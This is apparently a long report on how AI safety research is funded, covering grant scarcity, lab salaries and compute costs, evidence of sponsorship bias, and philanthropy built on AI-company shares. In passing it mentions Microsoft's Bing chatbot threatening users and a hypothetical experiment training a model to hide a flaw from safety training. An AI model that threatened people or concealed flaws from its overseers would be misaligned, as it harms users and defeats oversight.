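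This suggests that scientists who lose a public grant would often rather find another funder for the same work than move to a subject that still has money, which fits the shift to private sponsors in the study by Babina and colleagues. It also suggests that a funder changes a field mainly by deciding who can stay in it. AI researchers may switch subjects more easily than biologists, since they can usually keep the same software and hardware and don't have to rebuild a laboratory, but no comparable estimate exists for AI researchers.

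Some scientists will also accept lower pay to keep their freedom. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who had received several job offers after their postdoctoral training. Among the offers made to the same person, those from companies that let their scientists publish tended to have lower salaries. The pattern does not appear in comparisons between different people, because the best scientists get both better pay and more freedom.

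A frontier lab can spare its safety researchers this trade-off by paying them well and letting them publish. Stern's biologists gave up pay for the right to publish, but a safety researcher who joins such a lab may give up other things, such as the freedom to criticise their employer. Few people would know in advance how much that freedom will matter to them.

### American science budgets in 2025 and 2026

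The Trump administration proposed much deeper cuts than Congress made. Legal Planet's *How Trump’s War on Research Hurts the US Economy* (2025), an opinion post, described a budget request that would have cut federal research funding almost in half and noted that the government had already cancelled billions of dollars in university grants. Congress had kept fiscal 2025 budgets roughly level. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for about $3.9 billion for the NSF, less than half its previous budget. Congress gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 per cent less than the year before, and the NIH about $48.7 billion, slightly more.

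Even when Congress kept budgets level, agencies froze or ended some grants, in some cases because of their subject. The NIH also began to pay for more of its multi-year grants in full at the start. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year then takes $2.5 million from one year's budget instead of $500,000, so until older grants expire, the same budget pays for fewer new ones and applicants face lower odds.

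There is little evidence so far on how researchers have responded, beyond Harvard's accounts, in which private funders did not replace the lost federal money. In the study by Babina and colleagues, patenting rose from the second year after a cut, and publications fell in the second or third year. If researchers react the same way now, most effects of the 2025 disruption will appear from 2027 onwards.

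Few safety researchers had federal grants to lose, but the cuts can still affect the field. The federal government pays for most university research in mathematics and computer science, where many safety researchers train. If a machine learning professor can no longer pay for a doctoral student, that student may never reach the point of choosing between a university and an AI lab.

### Applying for money in AI safety

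Government institutes publish little about how many people apply for their safety grants, so the best figures come from philanthropic funders. The clearest case is grantmaking.ai, a Manifund programme that closed a round in July 2026 with $1 million to give and 581 applications. It funded 33 projects, or 5.7 per cent, with an average of about $30,000 each. The programme screened out 143 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 projects they wanted to support received no grant.

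Gross and Bergstrom's lottery fits this case well. If the programme had drawn its 33 winners at random from the 91 endorsed projects, the net gain per grant in the worked example would have been about 18 points instead of 11. The example overstates the waste, though, because it assumes applicants know the odds from experience. This was a first round, and many applicants probably reused existing proposals.

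Applicants to the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, had similar odds. In its first round, the fund gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. Both rounds were small, and an unusually easy application can attract many weak proposals, so these acceptance rates may be lower than those of the field as a whole.

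Established organisations had a different year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million across 115 grants. Its average grant rose from about $390,000 in 2025 to about $550,000. Coefficient Giving also appears to be making fewer, larger grants, although its database is slow to record new ones.

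Money is scarce mainly for people the large funders do not already know. Of the 13 main funders that Manifund lists, six take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8 per cent of the $1.85 billion forecast. The rest mostly find grantees themselves or invite proposals on subjects they have chosen. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, accepts emails from applicants but does not reply to most proposals. Coefficient Giving has a few open calls, including one for founders of new safety organisations, but funding is harder to get for someone who wants to work alone on an unpopular question.

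### The Long-Term Future Fund

For several years, researchers in this position usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, and gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. Grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000, enough to pay one person for a few months or a year. Its publicly recorded grants for 2025 total only $1.2 million.

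The fund closed in August 2026, during the largest expansion of philanthropic funding the field has had. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Institutions willing to handle small, awkward grants were scarcer than money, since donors who want to give away $1 billion can hardly do it in grants of $50,000.

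Much of the harm fell on people who had been waiting for decisions. The fund moved its live applications to the first round of Lightcone Commons, which expected to announce recommendations around 23 October. It had published none by 1 November, although it seems to have told the winners privately. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $900,000 of the old fund's remaining money. It warned applicants on its form of longer waits than the usual six to eight weeks, and it had published no grants of its own by 1 November. If such delays made NIH laboratories cut their spending by a fifth, they could easily end the work of an independent researcher, who usually has no university salary to fall back on.

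Other funders have taken over part of the role. By November 2026 BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. Its average grant is about $7,200, while the Long-Term Future Fund's was probably between $25,000 and $60,000. BlueDot therefore helps many more people, but mostly with a single project or a few weeks of work. It also offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to move into safety full-time, but these are meant only to get them started.

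The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has paused its PhD fellowship for autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. Schmidt Sciences is offering fellowships for 2027 at $160,000, with alignment and interpretability among the priorities, but it will fund at most three.

### Company salaries and computing power

Frontier labs can offer researchers more money and more certainty. According to the 2023 estimate of lab spending, a safety researcher cost $600,000 a year. The average grant from grantmaking.ai would cover less than three weeks of that. The highest pay has since risen a lot. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers went to very few people, most of whom did not work on safety, but they raise the pay that everyone else can ask for.

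Nonprofits have to compete with the labs' salaries. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, advertised engineering jobs in 2026 at $250,000 to $350,000. A university could rarely pay a postdoc a third of that. Foundations that match the labs' salaries can support fewer people, and the others lose some of their best people.

Researchers were moving to companies before the current AI boom. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. They also found that in 2021 the largest models from industry were on average 29 times bigger than those from universities. The figures cover AI in general and do not show how many people would have stayed at a university with better funding.

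Computing is a separate reason to leave academia, because even a well-paid academic may not be able to afford the computing an experiment needs. Suppose a researcher wants to train a medium-sized model to hide a flaw, and then test whether safety training removes it. She needs 64 specialised chips for three months, at $3 an hour each. Renting them costs about $415,000, almost three times the top of the Transformative AI Fund's typical range. A $1.5 million award from the American government's AI Forge programme would cover that, but it must also pay for the team.

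A researcher without enough public funding could use a smaller model and accept that her results may not apply to the largest ones. She could ask a company for free credits or apply to one of its calls for proposals. In 2026, for example, Google DeepMind and four other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and a British government research agency, issued a call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, offering up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per award. She could also take a job at an AI lab, which would solve both her computing and salary problems.

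Researchers can still join the labs when funding improves. A short grant may pay for the first paper that makes someone attractive to a lab, so a funder that supports many beginners for a few months could train people for the companies. That is a good outcome if the labs need more safety staff, but does little for independent research. Funders could check for this by publishing where their grantees work two years later.

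### From scarcity to dependence

People worry that scarce public money pushes researchers towards companies, which then gain influence over their work. There is some evidence for each step, but little of it comes from AI safety.

| Step | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants get no grant | Falling success rates at the NSF | Measured in one round: at least 58 endorsed projects unfunded |
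| They turn to company sponsors | Babina and colleagues: private funding rises modestly after federal cuts | Inferred |
| They leave for company jobs | Gross and colleagues: scientists left universities after defence cuts, many for industry | Measured for AI PhDs in general, with no link to lost grants |
| They need a company's computing or models | Little comparable evidence | Inferred from rental costs and model sizes |
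| The company gains influence over their work | Babina and colleagues: more company-owned patents, fewer basic papers | Inferred |

The second step is the most doubtful for AI safety. Babina and colleagues studied scientists who lost federal money in fields where companies were the obvious alternative. A safety researcher who fails to get a government grant can usually try a foundation first, and foundations have several times as much money to give as governments do. Scarce public money may therefore make researchers dependent on a few donors before it makes them dependent on companies. Company jobs and computing can attract researchers even when grants are plentiful, since a lab can outbid a generous government.

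The applicants to grantmaking.ai would make a useful first test. After one year and again after three, the programme could ask the 33 winners and the unsuccessful endorsed applicants who employs them, who pays for their computing and whether they still work on safety. The groups are too small to reveal modest differences, but the answers would show where unsuccessful applicants go. If most of them found other grants, as Jacob and Lefgren think NIH applicants did, the case for public money as a protection against companies would be weaker. If many had joined frontier labs while the winners had stayed independent, the case would be much stronger.

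## Whether the payer shapes the questions and the findings

Babina and colleagues found that scientists who lost federal money published less basic science and patented more, but their data cannot show whether a company sponsor changed any scientist's conclusions. A payer can affect research by picking people who already agree with it, leading researchers to study something else, or changing what they report. These effects are hard to tell apart from outside.

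Suppose a frontier lab offers grants for research on whether chatbots deceive their users. It influences the research through selection when it funds a professor whose earlier papers found deception to be rare, and she carries on as before. It redirects a second researcher, who wanted to study conversations that last for months but studies short ones because the call for proposals mentions only those. A third grantee finds deception in 1 per cent of short conversations and 8 per cent of long ones. Because she knows the lab will read her draft, she puts the lower figure in the abstract and the higher one in an appendix. The lab has influenced her reporting, and anyone who reads only the abstract will get the wrong idea. The first two papers may both be sound, but if the field were full of papers like them, researchers would know little about long conversations.

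Foundations and governments can affect research in the same ways, but most of the evidence is about companies.

### How selection can look like influence

Most studies of sponsorship compare how often sponsored and independent research reaches findings that suit the sponsor. Sponsors can produce a large gap just by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper on whether an AI system is safe. Fifty use methods that find systems safe 80 per cent of the time, and the other fifty use methods that do so 40 per cent of the time. Companies fund 20 researchers from the first group and 5 from the second. On average, 18 of the 25 sponsored papers (72 per cent) will find the system safe, compared with 42 of the other 75 (56 per cent). Sponsored papers are then 1.29 times as likely to be favourable, even though the funding has not changed anyone's questions, methods or results.

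The 16-point gap between sponsored and independent papers is also larger than the effect of company money on the field as a whole. Without any grants, 60 of the 100 papers would have been favourable. If the grants let each sponsored researcher publish three papers instead of one, the total becomes 96 out of 150, or 64 per cent, so the money has raised the favourable share by only 4 points.

Researchers' earlier work helps to separate selection from influence. If the sponsored researchers' papers were just as favourable before their first grant, the company selected them. If their papers became more favourable afterwards, and those of applicants who narrowly missed a grant did not, the money probably influenced them. Detecting influence over reporting requires comparing the paper with a plan that the researchers registered in advance, or reanalysing the raw data. The best test would be to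 decide by lottery who paid for each study, but funders do not work like that, so studies of sponsorship have to rely on weaker comparisons.

### Drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence because thousands of trials test the same basic question, whether a treatment works, and most of them declare their funders. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, published the standard summary, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017. Lundh and four colleagues searched for studies until 2015 and collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

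A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 in every 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies do.

| Outcome, sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
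| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The figure for harms is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

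Reviewers of medical research use standard "risk of bias" tools to check, for example, whether a trial assigned patients at random, concealed the assignment, kept track of the patients and reported all the outcomes it measured. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on these checks, except that sponsored ones more often had satisfactory blinding, which means that people in the trial did not know who was getting the drug. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that these tools cannot explain.

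The tools mostly assess one published trial at a time, so they can miss a company's decision to compare its drug with a weak rival or to leave a failed trial unpublished. A company can also test only drugs that looked promising in earlier work, which would produce more favorable results without any bias. This explains less well why conclusions match results less often in sponsored studies, since a better drug should improve both. Selection could still cause some of this mismatch if companies prefer researchers who write generously about modest results.

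Whether a company is the only funder also seems to matter. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the 303 trials that companies funded alone and 80 per cent of the 106 they funded with others. Both figures are very high, perhaps because doctors mostly cite trials that worked.

The findings of research reviews can also differ by sponsor. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so the quality checks would have given readers no special reason to distrust the sponsored ones. Four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

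Animal studies of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, partly contradict the pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the studies without company money. But 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others. One plausible explanation is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to fund expensive human trials, so they lose money if they overestimate the benefits, but not if they publish favourable conclusions. A frontier lab may have similar incentives. It needs accurate tests to decide whether a model is ready, but it benefits from publishing reassuring results, so its internal results may be more reliable than its published account of them.

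### Delay and secrecy

A sponsor can also affect the published record by holding results back. *Delay and secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2011) uses a 2008 survey that asked German academics whether their outside funding had led to a delay in publishing, a partial ban or a complete ban. Of the 341 respondents with some industry funding, 9 per cent reported a delay and 41 per cent a partial or complete ban. Of the 515 with outside funding but none from industry, 7 per cent reported a delay and 7 per cent a partial or complete ban.

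Restrictions were also more common when industry provided a larger share of a researcher's outside funding. For an average researcher, the estimated chance of a delay or ban rose from 25.3 to 29.7 per cent when that share was ten percentage points higher. Researchers who had published more reported fewer restrictions, which Czarnitzki and colleagues think may reflect their stronger bargaining position.

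Researchers who do not mind secrecy may be more willing to take company money, which would produce the same pattern even if the money did not affect their behaviour. When the economists adjusted for differences between researchers with and without outside funding, the estimated effect shrank by 18 per cent. They then used respondents' opinions of how transparently the European Union's referees had judged their proposals as an instrumental variable, since disillusioned applicants might turn to companies. The effect remained, but these opinions and gender together predicted industry funding only weakly, and the economists do not claim to have proved cause and effect. The survey also asked about all outside funding together, so someone with both a company contract and a ministry grant might have been reporting the ministry's restrictions.

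The survey did not ask which results the sponsors held back. Delay does little to bias the record if companies hold back good and bad news equally, but it does much more harm if they hold back mainly bad news. In AI safety, a short delay can be sensible when a paper describes a way around a model's safeguards.

### Company ties in AI research

Most research on company money in AI counts financial ties and does not examine findings. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among the 149 who had published enough information about their funding, 52 per cent had received a grant or award from a large technology company. With doctoral fellowships, internships and past jobs included, 84 per cent of those with enough information had some tie. Among the 33 with known funding who had published on AI ethics, 58 per cent had received a grant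 or award and 97 per cent had some tie.

Those percentages leave out nearly half of the professors because their web pages did not give enough information. If none of those left out had ties, the shares for all professors would be 29 and 47 per cent. The count dates from 2020, covers four elite universities and treats an internship twenty years ago as a tie. It shows that contact with large companies was normal among the people who study them, but not that the contact changed anybody's views.

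Abdalla and Abdalla rely on the history of tobacco for evidence of what company money can do. The American tobacco industry set up a council to fund independent scientists, and its lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and looked for research that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. When they could not find any, they funded basic research on cancer. Much of this work was good science, but the industry still used it to draw attention away from cigarettes. The public learned how the projects were chosen from documents released in lawsuits, and no comparable set of documents exists for AI companies.

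In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company money rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures probably understate companies' role, because employees who write papers as part of their jobs often have no grant to acknowledge.

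Gnewuch and colleagues report that the median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. They also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of other funded papers. That comparison is less useful because company-funded papers needed only 570 citations to count as highly cited, while the others needed 893. Companies may fund people who are already prominent, and some company papers introduce software that many later papers cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. The correlation between funding type and citations is 0.133, so funding type explains less than 2 per cent of the variation, not the 13.3 per cent that the paper gives.

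The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded papers mostly cite one another, but the evidence for this is weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 per cent more than average, but papers with other funding, and papers with none, had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group.

Readers can allow for an author's company ties only if they know about them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article by 17 researchers arguing that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note later added to the article stated that several authors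 had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

This was a clear failure of disclosure, but it does not show that the companies produced the argument. Casper and colleagues themselves describe the people who hold this view as diverse. A researcher who thinks AI is mostly beneficial is more likely to start an AI company, so the opinion could easily have come before the tie to the company.

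### Which safety topics companies leave out

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for redirection by comparing what companies and universities publish. They collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025: 383 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 from six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to sort the papers into eight subjects, and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses.

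Safety made up about 15 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with about 12 per cent of the universities'. But company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left ethics and bias to academics. Only 4 per cent of company papers covered what happens after release in areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or copyright. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, and argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid these subjects.

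The universities' figure was 6 per cent, however, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Companies may publish little because they don't want to reveal what their records of chatbot use show, and university researchers who want to study the subject may publish little because they cannot get those records. Keyword searches also miss papers that describe the same problem in other words, which makes a gap of two points hard to interpret.

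Lack of money can change what researchers study even without a sponsor's influence. Bo and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had designed a $300,000 study of how people work with AI but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another interviewee estimated that computational papers cost less than $1,000 each. A field with little money will therefore test models more than it studies the people who use them, whoever funds it.

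### Choices that change a result

The best-documented cases of technology companies influencing how findings are reported come from social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) compared how Meta's researchers and their collaborators treated good and bad news. One internal study of whether Facebook improves well-being accepted any result that chance alone would produce less than 10 per cent of the time. A joint study with academics on the 2020 American election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of outcomes measured. It found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Trump by 2.6 per cent. Chance alone would produce such a result 1.5 per cent of the time before the correction and 7.6 per cent after it, so the researchers did not count it as significant. The result would have passed the well-being study's test even after the correction.

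The stricter test is good practice when a study measures many outcomes, and different people designed the two studies. The comparison shows how much discretion researchers have, but it does not prove that anyone at Meta used it on purpose.

Another, less excusable problem in the election research is that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the academics were measuring its effects, and the published paper did not mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but that could not protect them from a change only the company knew about. Outside researchers who test an AI model on a company's servers face the same risk if the company updates the model or its filters during the study.

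### Better resources, and criticism from inside

Company money can also make research better. Sponsored drug trials had better blinding, and AI companies have computing power, real-world usage data and experienced staff that few universities can match. Bo and colleagues acknowledge these advantages, although several researchers they interviewed distrusted company evidence. One doctoral student thought many people in AI safety hold the opposite prejudice, because they believe much of the good work has come from outside traditional academia.

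Labs also publish findings that look bad for their products. Strauss and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic described people using its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake accounts for political campaigns. A company that only wanted to reassure the public would probably not have published it. But Strauss and colleagues point out that company disclosures almost all concern malicious users. Companies publish much less about harm from ordinary commercial use, such as a chatbot that people find hard to stop using, and this harm would reflect worse on their own decisions.

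Companies do not always disclose their findings, even when the research is honest. Exxon's scientists made accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s, but the company did not disclose them. Meta's staff studied Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health, and the public learned of the research when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the documents. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong.

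A lab's papers criticising its own work are good evidence that its researchers can find problems, but weaker evidence of how many problems there are. Suppose a lab runs 20 safety studies and half of them find something serious. It publishes eight of the ten reassuring studies and three of the ten critical ones, perhaps because it has already fixed those three problems. Outsiders then see 11 papers, of which 27 per cent are critical, compared with 50 per cent of all the studies the lab ran. All 11 papers may be accurate, and the lab can fairly say that it publishes criticism of itself. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew that the lab had run 20 studies.

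### Testing for sponsorship bias in AI safety

No published study appears to have tested directly whether company-funded AI safety research reaches more favourable results than independent research on the same question. Even the comparison by Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which labs report safety tests of a new model. Sponsorship bias would matter most in those results.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20 per cent of the papers contained any sign of a company link. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42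 per cent had such a tie. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company support.

Papers with industry ties were most common in research on how users share misinformation, and least common in research on how the platforms themselves work. That suits companies that would rather blame harm on their users than on their products. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or supported people whose priorities already suited them. They compared the papers' subjects, not their findings, so their study cannot show whether companies influenced what researchers reported.

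It would be hard to test for a sponsorship effect in AI safety the way medicine does, by comparing sponsored and independent studies. If independent evaluations found a model safe half the time, and sponsorship had the same effect as in drug trials, researchers would need about 200 evaluations in each group to detect it reliably. The field has too few comparable evaluations. But AI safety has an advantage over medicine, because two teams can test exactly the same model. Researchers could match each result in a lab's system card with an outside evaluator's result for the same model and danger, which would need far fewer cases.

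The lab's team and the outside team would need equal access to the models. Outsiders with less access would probably find fewer problems, which would make the lab look like the harsher critic even if it had softened its report. Both teams would also need to register their methods in advance, so that neither could change its standard after seeing the results. Foundations fund many outside evaluators, so the comparison would show how company-funded results differ from foundation-funded ones, but a difference would not by itself establish which was wrong. A government institute that tested the same models would provide a third result.

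## Philanthropy built on AI wealth

Foundations pay for much of the outside testing that could show whether AI labs' own safety results are reliable. That testing is a weaker check on the labs if the foundations' money comes from shares in them. Most of that money has so far come from older technology fortunes. But Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their new wealth.

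### What donors own

The largest fortune behind AI safety research came from Facebook. Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are giving away $20 billion. Coefficient Giving, which the couple funds, directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million came from other donors, so the couple supplied about four-fifths.

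Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors and for a time attended its board meetings without a vote. In early 2025 the couple moved his stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

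The nonprofit that owns the shares may well be Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, but the report does not confirm this. If it is, the largest budget in AI safety depends partly on Anthropic's share price, though that may not be true if the owner is a charity that funds something else. The couple could settle the question by naming the nonprofit.

Jaan Tallinn made his money at Skype. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a news report from before the listing, names him among the company's first investors. It is unclear how much of Anthropic he still owns, so outsiders cannot tell how much the $34.1 million he is giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round depends on the company.

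The OpenAI Foundation's tie to a lab is much plainer. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported for the news site Axios that the foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint its board. He valued the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued the company at $852 billion, according to the online briefing AI Coachella Valley (2026), so the stake is probably worth nearer $220 billion. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which includes model safety. An evaluator funded by the foundation would be testing the products of a company whose directors the foundation appoints.

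Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, a company that the seven own holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits, so they can donate most of their ordinary shares and keep all of those votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors, while a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic elects the other four. A nonprofit that relied on the founders' gifts would therefore depend on people who still run one of the companies it might criticise.

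In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

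The fund may do little for outside safety research. Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value. Its main example of what the fund might pay for is help for workers made worse off by AI. Anthropic will also own the fund outright, so any safety grants would be company funding rather than philanthropy.

The table shows what these holdings and pledges are worth. The Anthropic figures use the offer price of $83 a share.

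| Source of money | What it consists of | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $220bn | Value comes from a private funding round |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity | $112bn | No public timetable for giving |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $75bn | Needed stockholder approval; unclear who will run it |
| Other Anthropic pledges, including those of staff | About 7.5% of Anthropic | $110bn | Inferred from the company's statement that all pledges come to about 20% of its shares |
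| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake | Early Anthropic shares | Billions | Unnamed nonprofit owns them |
| Jaan Tallinn | Early investment in Anthropic | Unknown | Current holding unclear |

### The projection of $40 billion a year

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American giving. The estimate builds on a calculation made in May by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of charitable assets. Donors who spent 10 per cent of that each year would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modelled projection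 and that nobody has committed to it.

The estimate of assets looks reasonable. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, the co-founders' pledge and the Anthropic fund alone come to about $407 billion, although Ransohoff may have counted differently.

The spending rate is much more doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation said it planned to invest more than $1 billion over a year, which is less than half a per cent of its stake. According to Manifund, that target counts approved grant agreements, and the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September. At half a per cent a year, $370 billion of assets would provide less than $2 billion for all causes, about a twentieth of Berger's figure.

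Other donors may be quicker, but they also face obstacles. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. It quoted Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". However, Anthropic matches its employees' gifts with its own shares, and about half of employees take part.

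The share that would go to AI safety is also unknown. If donors gave $37 billion a year and 5 per cent of it went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion, as much as it is forecast to receive from all philanthropy in 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation's spending rate, 5 per cent would be less than $100 million. Anthropic's staff probably care more about AI safety than most donors do, so their share could well be above 5 per cent. But they have also shown interest in global health and animal welfare.

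The expected money is already changing what foundations do. Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures are speeding up their giving to global health, partly because they expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years, from both Good Ventures and others (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Coefficient Giving was also preparing for larger growth across its causes in 2027 and 2028. Organisations that hire based on this forecast will be in trouble if the money arrives late or not at all.

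### Budgets that follow share prices

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's second day of trading, its shares fell back to about $83 before closing at $88.91. That 7 per cent difference changed the value of the co-founders' pledge by about $8 billion in a few hours, more than four times the philanthropic funding forecast for the field that year. No grant depended on the price that afternoon, but a foundation that holds lab shares has to plan around the share price over several years.

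An evaluator that seems to have several independent funders can still depend on the price of lab shares. Suppose its budget is $10 million. Foundation A owns only lab shares and gives $4 million. Foundation B has half its assets in lab shares and also gives $4 million, while foundation C owns no lab shares and gives $2 million. Each foundation spends a fixed fraction of its assets every year. If lab shares fall by 60 per cent, A gives $1.6 million, B gives $2.8 million and C still gives $2 million. The evaluator's income falls by more than a third, to $6.4 million, even though no funder supplied more than 40 per cent of the original budget.

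New applicants would do worse. Foundation B's whole budget falls by 30 per cent, so if it had already promised 70 per cent of the old budget to existing grantees, it has nothing left for anyone else.

The loss could also come at a bad time. A serious accident with an AI model, or a law that slowed the labs down, would probably lower the labs' share prices just as the public wanted more outside scrutiny. Donors might respond to an accident by giving more, but from a smaller fortune. Foundations can reduce this risk by selling shares early or by basing each year's budget on their average assets over several years.

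Some safety organisations remember the 2022 failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, after which some grantees of its philanthropic Future Fund had to return money. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that the stake was sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes the argument that Anthropic employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody could take back their donations even if the whole industry collapsed. Grants already paid would then be safe, but a collapse could still reduce the following year's grants.

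Donors who own shares in AI labs also lose money when a safety finding delays a product. Donors who have promised to give their shares away still have an interest in the price. Suppose a founder has pledged shares worth $10 billion and believes the money will save many lives. A finding that lowers the share price by 5 per cent would cost the charities she supports $500 million, and she may mind that more than losing the money herself.

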